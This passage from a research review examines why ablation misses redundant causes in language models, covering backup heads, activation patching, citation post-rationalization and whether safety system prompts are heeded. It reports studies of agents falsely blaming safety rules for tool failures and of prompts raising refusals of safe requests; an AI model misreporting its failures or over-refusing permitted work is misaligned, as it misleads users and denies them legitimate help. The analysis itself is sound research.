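| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 0.25 |
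| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 0.75 |

Mathstral's training focused on mathematical reasoning, and it wrote out its steps unprompted. Llama sometimes gave an answer first and then tried to justify it. I added the last column to check for saturation, since the first two models were closer to 100%. The gap remains in log-odds, with the phrase helping Llama at least three times as much, so saturation doesn't explain all of it. The three models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of writing out steps unprompted.

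Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave each model the same questions under three conditions, one of which blocked spontaneous reasoning. In the first, they asked the model to reason step by step, and in the second, they asked for only the final answer. In the third, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

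Asking for only the answer often failed to prevent reasoning. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, still gave long replies to 79% of the questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with its reasoning mode off. The researchers classified 80 of these long replies, and all contained a reasoning step. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the model's accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced answers.

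The difference between those gains is roughly what redundancy predicts. If the model already reasons on a share w of the questions, the prompt can help only on the remaining 1 − w, so the measured gain should be about

(1 − w) × gain over forced answers.

With w = 0.79, this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The formula also worked fairly well across 29 open-weight models on mathematics. It didn't help on HotpotQA. Answers there are often long names, so a long reply doesn't indicate reasoning, and chain-of-thought added little anyway.

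Changing one sentence in the request made some models reason more often in their supposedly direct answers. On GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy on the requested answers rose with the share of long replies in every model where that share varied substantially, while accuracy on the forced answers stayed flat. The measured benefit of chain-of-thought therefore depended on how well the comparison prompt suppressed reasoning.

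The 16-point figure measures the value of written reasoning, not the effect of the instruction alone. In the forced condition, neither the instruction nor the habit can produce reasoning, so the comparison is like deleting both copies of a repeated line. To test whether the instruction alone would make the model reason, the researchers would need a version of Qwen4-Max without the habit. Ariel and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer can also disturb a model in other ways.

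An input can even seem harmful because it suppresses a useful default behavior. Ariel and colleagues showed models five solved problems, with answers but no working, before the real question. On GSM8K, this lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when the models could respond freely and raised it by 2.87 points when they had to answer immediately. The problems helped somewhat as examples, but they also discouraged the models from reasoning, cutting the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%.

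### Citations to passages the model may not have used

When a model answers from retrieved documents, developers often have it cite the passage behind each statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make a distinction like the one between corroborative and contributive attribution. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that says so. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation looks identical to a faithful one. They found it in up to 57% of citations, although *Cited but Unused* notes that the 57% figure comes from a condition designed to provoke it.

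Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with tighter controls. They took four consecutive words from a statement the model had written, added them to a retrieved passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer and cited the summary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved its citations to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

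Their controls show why default behaviour matters here too. In another version, they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different statement, and the model cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases. It cited the same passages in 100% of cases with no words added, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words made citation more likely.

Moving a citation with four words shows that citations can follow surface wording, but it doesn't show where the answer came from, because the original article was still in the prompt and the model may also have remembered the fact. *Cited but Unused* tests this by replacing a value, such as a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking again. A claim counted as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, between 1.2%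 and 15.7% of claims came from memory by this definition, and the four larger models nearly always cited a passage for these claims too.

Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 of its claims without any documents, so deleting the documents would have left those values available from memory. But when the researchers edited the documents to give a false value, the model followed it in 191 of the 220 cases. In one answer, it wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. In most cases, then, the documents were redundant for the original answer, but the model wasn't ignoring them.

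Attribution scores did poorly at telling the two groups of claims apart. On Qwen2.5-7B, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.541 and ContextCite 0.507. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random claim from one group above a random claim from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the documents reached 0.78, but that comparison mostly reflected whether the model knew the fact, and it was less accurate among facts the model did know.

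The results depended on how the researchers edited the documents. They first changed the passages but not the titles, so a passage could date an event to 2029 under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics." A model that read 2016 from the heading then seemed to be answering from memory. Correcting this lowered the rate of apparent answers from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model may therefore reject an absurd date but still rely on the same document for a plausible one.

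If a model follows a false value in the document, that doesn't prove its original answer came from the document. The model may have answered from memory when its memory and the document agreed, and followed the document when they conflicted. *Cited but Unused* calls it an open problem to separate what a model knew from what it used.

### When the labels are wrong

Researchers met the same difficulty earlier with in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt might show several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then a new one to classify. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels with random ones hardly reduced performance. One plausible explanation was that models ignored the labels and learned only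 the format and the possible answers.

A model that knows what "positive" means can classify reviews without any labels to learn from. Random labels also don't teach a consistent alternative, because with two options about half of them are still correct. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a stricter test, in which every label is reversed. A model with 80% accuracy on normal examples would drop to 20% if it followed the reversed labels perfectly. Large models fell below chance. GPT-3 models fell to about chance, which suggests that the labels weakened the models' default without overturning it. The accuracy of small models barely changed.

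*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a pattern similar to the one in the coding study. Two small models, Zamba2-1.2B and Mamba2-1.3B, gained very little from correctly labelled examples but did much worse when all the labels were wrong. When the researchers consistently swapped the answers in both the examples and the test questions, so that prior knowledge no longer gave the right answer, all the models learned the swapped task. The correct labels had seemed almost useless only because the models could already do the original task.

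Other models don't follow reversed labels. *Symbol tuning* reports that models trained to follow instructions could not, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small LLMs cannot. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Prompting alone did very badly, while methods that also changed the weights did much better. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did adopt reversed labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than to adopt a persona.

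In the coding, reasoning, citation and labelling studies, removing or contradicting the other source revealed an effect that the ordinary comparison had missed. The models that kept their usual labels show that contradiction is the harder test, because the input has to outweigh the other source instead of just replacing it.

The additive toy model shows how an input can fail this test and still have a large effect. Suppose a model's default favours the correct label with log-odds of 6, and the examples add or subtract 4. Correct labels give log-odds of 10 and reversed labels give 2. If the model always chooses the more likely label, it gives the same answer in both cases, even though reversing the labels lowers the log-odds by 8. Labels with no prior meaning, such as "foo" and "bar," would bring the default close to zero. The examples could then determine the answer, and a model that ignored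 them would have to guess.

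## How does redundancy inside the network hide working parts?

Researchers also use ablation to study a network's internal parts. If another part does the same job, the part they remove can score near zero, like one of two copies of a line in a prompt.

In a transformer, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP processes the information at each position. At the end, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. Because each head and MLP adds to the same vector, researchers can estimate how much one of them directly raises a token's logit, and compare this with how the logit changes when they remove that part.

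### Patching in two directions

Setting a part's output to zero can show that the part matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching instead replaces its activation, meaning its output on one prompt, with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

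1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the fact of interest, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one part's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output shifts between "Rome" and "Paris".
5. Repeat for each part.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the patch changes only the information about which landmark it is.

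The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Here, the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the normal answer. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and if the normal answer comes back, that activation is sufficient to restore it.

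Suppose part C determines the answer and takes input from parts A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, noising A alone does nothing because B is still clean, but denoising A alone restores the answer.

| Circuit | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone | Parts that noising finds | Parts that denoising finds |
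|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Breaks the answer | No effect | A, B and C | C |
| C = A OR B | No effect | Restores the answer | C | A, B and C |

Deleting one of two redundant lines is like noising A in the OR case, because B is still present. Denoising A tests it with B absent, which is the condition under which a redundant line qualifies as a cause in Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition.

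Denoising can also miss working parts. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising finds the words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains what the earlier parts contributed.

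### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller argues that ablating one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. A layer's neurons all act at once, and some probably have similar effects. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, removing either one barely changes the third. Two neurons can also look interchangeable because the test is narrow. For example, one might detect geography terms and the other political terms, while both help the model name countries. Testing the model on more varied questions could distinguish them.

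Mueller argues that missing a few parts could bias the overall picture, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Researchers might otherwise accept these omissions, since there are so many parts to search.

Mueller argues that removing one neuron can have little effect because several others can still bring a later neuron to nearly the same value. This answers a second objection, that rocks and windows are a poor guide to neural networks because activations vary by degree, so even a partial cause should leave a measurable trace. Researchers also usually choose a cut-off and discard every part whose effect falls below it, so a small but measurable effect can be treated as no effect.

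The objection still has some force. When contributions add up, each part affects the logits, as the instruction did in the additive toy model. Mueller concedes that this will often happen in neural networks, and that researchers had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. The cases documented by 2024 were of preemption, in which a backup acts only after the main cause is gone.

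### Heads that take over

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the best-known case in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They studied unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If a sentence about Mary and John shopping stops after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

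Three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. The researchers found them by patching each head's direct path to the output while holding the other attention heads fixed. When they then replaced all three heads' outputs with averages from similar sentences that had three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had compensated for the knocked-out name movers. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct influence after the knockout and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the wrong name.

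Mueller says that in preemption, simple ablation would find the main cause but miss the backup. However, ablation finds the main cause only if the backup compensates incompletely. In GPT-2 small, the backups compensated nearly completely, so a researcher who relied on ablation could have dismissed the name movers as well as their backups.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a head and its backup as an OR gate, but the comparison is imperfect because the backup may be inactive in the normal run. If it is, its clean activation doesn't contain the answer, so denoising won't reveal it either. A researcher has to disable the main head first to detect the backup.

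Backups also make it hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so matching the behaviour doesn't show that a researcher has found both. They therefore knocked out the same heads in their proposed 26-head circuit and in the full model, and checked whether the two still agreed. Knocking out randomly chosen heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. A search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something important.

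A simpler circuit without the backups came closer to the full model's logit difference (within 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit), but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They named the compensation after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

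They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the top answer's logit. For most prompts and layers, this total effect was smaller than the layer's direct effect, meaning what the layer itself adds to that logit. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

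In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer directly added 2 to the answer's logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Compensation also closely tracked the size of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

Some of this is weaker suppression rather than backup behaviour. Late MLPs often lower the top answer's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lower it less when an attention layer stops promoting that answer. At layer 23, this reduction in erasure accounted for almost the entire response, while attention layers played a larger part earlier in the network.

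Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, and there is no backup. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the head's correct net contribution. Now suppose that there is no subtraction, but a second head adds 0.7 when the first is removed. The logit again falls by 0.3, although the first head had been contributing the full 1. Ablation gives the same result in both cases, but only the second is preemption. The 92% figure is therefore strong evidence of compensation but much weaker evidence of backup causes.

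McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produced it or to the parts that would have compensated. They suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation may help answer this.

### How general is self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text by removing single heads instead of whole layers. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

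Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later changes restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without the head. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct an individual head's score.

Self-repair even occurred where no later head or MLP could respond. Before computing the logits, a model rescales its final vector, in a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. They warn that self-repair may partly be a side effect of putting the network into states that no real prompt would produce. Replacing an output with zeros is especially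 likely to change the vector's length.

Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup heads are a separate type. On more general text, they observed GPT-2's backup name movers moving names without any ablation. They speculate that several heads can do the job, and that whichever comes first in the network removes the signal that it still needs doing. This explanation fits name movers better than it fits heads that do more basic copying, which didn't seem to show self-repair.

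More recent evidence suggests that some correction happens in normal runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven open model families. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added content in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that removal is drastic enough to take the model outside its normal states, and that this response may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. GPT-2 didn't show the cancelling pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

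### Sorting the connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify connections between parts as AND, OR or ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. In their small test network, the OR gate computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where x is the sum of the inputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For positive inputs this equals min(1, x), the function that Shrikumar and colleagues used to show that gradients vanish when two inputs are redundant.

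Chen and colleagues compare three ways of searching for a circuit. Greedy search tests connections one at a time and leaves out those that seem unimportant. The learned-mask method trains switches to keep as few connections as possible while preserving the output. The gradient method estimates the effects of all connections at once, each with the others in place. The table shows what each method recovers from a two-input gate.

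| Direction and method | AND gate | OR gate | ADDER gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, greedy search or learned mask | Both inputs | One input | Both inputs |
| Noising, gradient estimate | Both inputs | Neither | Both inputs |
| Denoising, greedy search or learned mask | One input | Both inputs | Both inputs |
| Denoising, gradient estimate | Neither | Both inputs | Both inputs |

Greedy noising finds only one input of an OR gate because it leaves out the first input it tests, which makes the second necessary. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search. With a learned mask, it depends on the random starting values. Two researchers could therefore find different circuits in the same model that both reproduce its behaviour.

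Running both noising and denoising distinguishes the gates, because connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 small, using the name task from Wang and colleagues. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output. Removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second from an ADDER gate added substantially to the damage.

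The combined method is also useful for disabling a behaviour. On three language tasks, removing the circuit found using both directions damaged performance more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, because the noising-only circuit omitted some redundant routes.

The search method affects how common each gate appears to be. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. The gradient method found far fewer OR connections, and the learned mask found few AND or OR connections. We therefore can't use these proportions to estimate how much of GPT-2 small is redundant. But ADDER gates contributed the most to the output under every method, which supports Mueller's view that many effects are additive.

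Chen and colleagues then compared the gates that greedy search found with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to heads. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles, and each seemed to supply a necessary step. Heads that fed into the same OR gate almost always shared a role, so they seemed to be redundant ways of performing one function. For example, several heads that detect a repeated name fed into a single head that steers the name movers away from that name. This pattern comes from one task in one small model.

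These OR gates are closer to simultaneous overdetermination than the backup heads are. Denoising uses activations from the normal run, so if either input alone can restore the effect, both must already have been carrying the information. But the labels depend on which connections are included in each circuit. If the noising circuit is smaller than the denoising one, some additive connections look like OR gates. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections. They tested only GPT-2 small, so their results don't settle Mueller's question about large models.

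### Two routes to one refusal

Neither Heimersheim and Nanda nor Chen and colleagues tested the OR case on refusals, so applying it to a safety line is an inference. Suppose the same later parts of a network produce a refusal whether the prompt or the model's training calls for it. Patching the line's contribution out of a normal run would then change little, because the model's training would still drive those parts. Patching it into a run where the model would otherwise comply might produce a refusal.

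The table lists the changes in the log-odds of refusal that the toy models predict. The normal run has both the line and a supportive default. The other run starts with neither, at log-odds of −4.

| How the line works | Patching it out of the normal run | Patching it into the other run |
|---|---|---|
| Either the line or the default is enough | 0 | +8 |
| The line adds 4 to the default | −4 | +4 |
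| Refusal needs both | −8 | 0 |
| The model ignores the line | 0 | 0 |

Telling all four rows apart takes both noising and denoising, because noising alone gives the same result for the first and last rows, and denoising alone gives the same result for the third and last.

A suitable run to patch into is hard to find. It should contain a request of type X, because the line applies only to those requests, but the model must comply with that request by default. Some requests may not trigger the trained disposition. Otherwise, researchers could use a copy of the model from before its safety training, though activations saved from one version may not work the same way in another.

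Where they patch also matters. If they restore the parts that produce the refusal, the refusal returns regardless of what originally caused it. If they copy every activation at the line's position, the effect is the same as putting the line back into the prompt, because activations there don't depend on anything that comes later. Patching the heads that carry information from the line to the point where the model begins its answer would be more informative.

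Even this could miss a line that works as a backup. If those heads are inactive whenever the trained disposition acts first, activations saved from a normal run won't contain the line's contribution. Researchers would have to disable the trained route and see which heads take over, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

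## Does a safety instruction with no measured effect go unheeded?

Patching can trace an instruction's route through a network, but whether the model heeds the instruction also depends on what counts as heeding. Philosophers of law ask a similar question about people. Joseph Raz, in the 1990 edition of *Practical Reason and Norms*, distinguishes conforming to a reason from complying with it. People conform to a reason if they do what it favors, whatever their motive, and comply only if they do it for that reason. A driver stuck behind a tractor conforms to the speed limit without complying with it. Frederick Schauer similarly points out in *The Force of Law* (2015) that acting as the law requires doesn't show that people are obeying it, since most wouldn't commit murder even if it were legal.

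The auditor's model refuses requests of type X 98.2% of the time even without an instruction to do so. Its refusals when the instruction is present are therefore weak evidence that it is following the instruction.

### Two things "heed" could mean

It isn't clear what it means for a language model to act for a reason, but two causal claims come close to that idea. One is that the instruction caused this particular output. The other is that the model would follow the instruction wherever its default behaviour differed from what the instruction requires.

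A safety instruction might produce refusals on ordinary requests but be too weak to prevent compliance when the model's default strongly favours complying. Or the model's trained disposition might have produced every refusal so far, while the instruction would take over if that disposition failed, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The second claim matters more for safety. Developers write a refusal line largely for requests that training didn't cover well, so they need the line to work on those requests. When the model would have refused anyway, whether the line or training gets the credit matters for explaining the refusal, but it doesn't change how well users are protected. From here on, a model "heeds" an instruction if it would follow the instruction where its default behavior differs, and "ignores" it otherwise.

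Heeding is a matter of degree, and in the additive toy model it depends on how strong the contrary default is. An instruction that adds 4 to the log-odds of refusal produces 88% refusals when the default log-odds are −2, 50% when they are −4, and 1.8% when they are −8.

Small changes in a request can also affect whether a model follows an instruction. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on groups of ten closely related prompts, and counted a group as passed only if the model got all ten right. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions but passed only about 78% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. Changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many of Qwen3-8B's responses fail. The group measure is harsh, since a model that passed each prompt independently 97.6% of the time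 would also score about 78%. The instructions concerned format, not safety. Still, one example of a model following a rule against its default is weak evidence that it would do so across all the requests the rule covers.

### How training copies an instruction into the weights

Developers sometimes make an instruction redundant on purpose. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present and then drops the prompt. It works as follows:

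1. Choose a context C, such as a set of instructions or example conversations.
2. Put C in front of ordinary text X, and record the probabilities that the original model p₀ gives to each next token.
3. Train a copy of the model, p_θ, to give the same probabilities for X without seeing C.

The training minimises

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

Distillation copies the effect of having C in the prompt, whereas ordinary training on C makes the model more likely to produce text like C. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on that list doesn't start by predicting 64, although it picks up the pattern once someone begins counting.

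The prompt in the original experiment consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. In the larger models, distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. But contractors who compared responses slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it over the distilled one about 53% of the time.

In the additive toy model, suppose the default log-odds of refusing a type X request are 0, so the model refuses half of them, and the refusal line adds 4. Distilling the line raises the default to 4. If someone then puts the line back in the prompt, its attribution score depends on whether it adds to the new default or merely duplicates it.

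| Model | Refusals without the line | Refusals with the line | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 50% | 98.2% | 0.675 |
| After, line adds to the default | 98.2% | 99.97% | 0.018 |
| After, either is enough | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0 |

The middle row describes the auditor's model. Its safety instruction has almost no measured effect because training with the same instruction already made the behavior the model's default. The training loss only covers text without C in front of it, so it can't be used to determine which of the last two rows applies. It also doesn't guarantee that the distilled model would still follow the instruction in cases where the behavior trained into its weights had failed.

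*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained a medical and a safety system prompt into four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so that users could deploy the models without the prompts.

Developers also train models on written statements of how they should behave. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic trained the model after the initial phase with the aim of aligning its behaviour with the values in a document called Claude's constitution. A business that builds on Claude and repeats one of those values in its system prompt is asking for behaviour that Anthropic already tried to train into the model. But training can fall short on some requests, and repeating the value could still have an effect on those.

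### "Seen" but not "acted upon"?

Usama and Chang make the most direct case that models register safety instructions without heeding them. An alternative explanation is that the models were already doing what the safety prompts required on the study's general queries.

This rival explanation fits the results for all five categories well. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the prompts and on the kinds of query that Usama and Chang describe.

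| Category | Example | Layers altered | Queries on which it asks for something different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% | Nearly all |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points." | 44.5% | Nearly all |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% | Some |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% | Few or none |
| Minimal | "Respond to the user." | 4.9% | None |

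Usama and Chang come close to this explanation. They say that one would predict the ordering from what each type of instruction demands, and that safety prompts only require refusing a narrow class of requests.

Both explanations fit the results from larger models. Safety prompts altered 5.1% of layers in Qwen-2.5-72B and 9.1% in LLaMA-3.1-70B, which Usama and Chang take as evidence that the shallowness persists in large models. But these models answered the same kind of queries as the smaller ones, so the rival explanation also predicts low figures.

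The evidence that models had "seen" the safety instructions, which came from the classifier that identified a prompt's category, is also weaker than it looks. One of the four prompts in the safety category was the permissive prompt, so the classifier was scored as correct when it grouped that prompt with an order to refuse. The classifier was also tested on the same 19 prompts it was trained on, with only the queries changed, so it could succeed by recognising individual prompts even if the activations didn't represent a rule about refusing.

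### What the similarity measure leaves out

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity index in the study, can miss changes that matter. For each query, Usama and Chang put a layer's activations in a table with one row per token, subtract each column's average, and compare the tables with and without the system prompt. If a prompt adds the same vector to every token's activation, subtracting the averages removes that vector. The index stays at 1, so the layer counts as unaltered.

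A uniform shift of this kind could still affect refusals. Usama and Chang cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal, and researchers often steer a model by adding one fixed vector at every position. The classifier would easily detect such a shift because it uses the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. A uniform shift toward refusal could therefore produce high classifier accuracy even though the index detects changes in almost no layers. Nobody has shown that safety prompts work this way, and later layers might turn a uniform shift into a change that the index detects. But the gap between the two measures doesn't by itself show that an instruction is represented in the model without affecting its behavior.

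The 0.95 cut-off also hides smaller effects. Comparisons within a single prompt condition gave an average index of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. A layer at 0.96 would count as unaltered even though it would be about twelve standard deviations below that average.

Usama and Chang reported a correlation of 0.997 between restrictive and permissive prompts. For each kind of prompt, they recorded how far every layer moved from its state without a prompt, and then correlated the two lists of distances. The lists don't include directions, so the correlation could be high even if the two kinds of prompt moved the layers in different directions.

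They prove that when a prompt changes a layer's activations by E, the first-order terms in E cancel, so for small changes the drop in CKA depends on the square of E. The opposite change, −E, therefore produces nearly the same drop. Two prompts would have almost perfectly correlated profiles even if one pushed every layer toward refusal and the other pushed every layer equally far toward compliance. Correlation also ignores overall size, so one prompt could have twice the effect of the other at every layer without lowering the correlation.

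Usama and Chang note that equal CKA values don't imply identical activations, and they suggest that both kinds of prompt act on the same small part of activation space. One kind could still increase refusal while the other decreases it. The correlation supports the claim that the two kinds affect the same layers in similar proportions on general queries, but not the stronger claim that they are computationally indistinguishable. A useful control would be to correlate safety prompts with unrelated ones, such as the prompt about a French-trained chef, because most short prompts may have similarly shaped profiles.

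Two other checks link the index to behaviour, but neither concerns refusal. Across the 17 models, those with more altered layers also gave more varied answers under the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761. This correlation compares models with one another, not safety prompts with personas. The other check swapped activations on coding queries and measured what share of the output looked like code. The study therefore does not show whether these models would follow a safety prompt when given a harmful request.

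### Changing the prompt on harmful requests

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) did use harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts from eight families with different priorities, such as refusing, answering directly or asking for clarification. They gave ten open-weight models 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

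A rise in refusals can mean that a model has become better at recognising unsafe requests or that it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model is more willing to refuse either.

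The average c was 0.302 under prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.553 under prompts that prioritised answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. With d′ at 2.4, close to the study's averages, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′. More specific wording also lowered c without reliably changing d′.

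The system prompts clearly affected these models' behavior. But the statistical tests compared the prompts only with each other, not with the condition that had no system prompt. If a model already refuses unsafe requests by default, the refusing prompts might add nothing, and the answering prompts might account for the whole gap by lowering the refusal rate. The result would then show that the model behaves differently under the two kinds of prompt, but not that the refusing prompts raise the refusal rate above the default.

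The contrast between the answering and refusing prompts was also mild. Some answering prompts told the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and some refusing prompts warned against refusing harmless ones. Prompts with directly opposite instructions might have produced a larger gap.

The three commercial models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests per prompt in this analysis, so the evidence about them is thin. An eight-billion-parameter model labelled the responses. One human rater checked 105 of the labels and agreed with 69% of them, including the labels on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater considered refusals.

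An instruction can change a model's behaviour without the model following it precisely. For example, a model told to "refuse requests that may enable harm" may refuse more of those requests but also more safe ones. The instruction doesn't cover safe requests, so the model has followed it only in part.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It studied AI agents whose tools had failed and looked for cases where the agent told the user a safety or privacy rule was to blame. Adding safety language to the system prompt made these false explanations more common in all four models tested. There were only 15 cases under the safety prompt, and nine of them involved a tool for fetching medical records. A test that measured only whether the safety language affected the output would have found an effect, but giving false explanations was not part of the instruction.

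A small effect is just as hard to interpret. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research questions, tried four alternative system prompts on 36 questions and five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points in the two Claude models, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points in the other three. The ranges alone fit two explanations for the Claude results. The models might have made little use of the prompts, or their training might already have determined their response to most of the questions.

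### Instructions that meet a weak default

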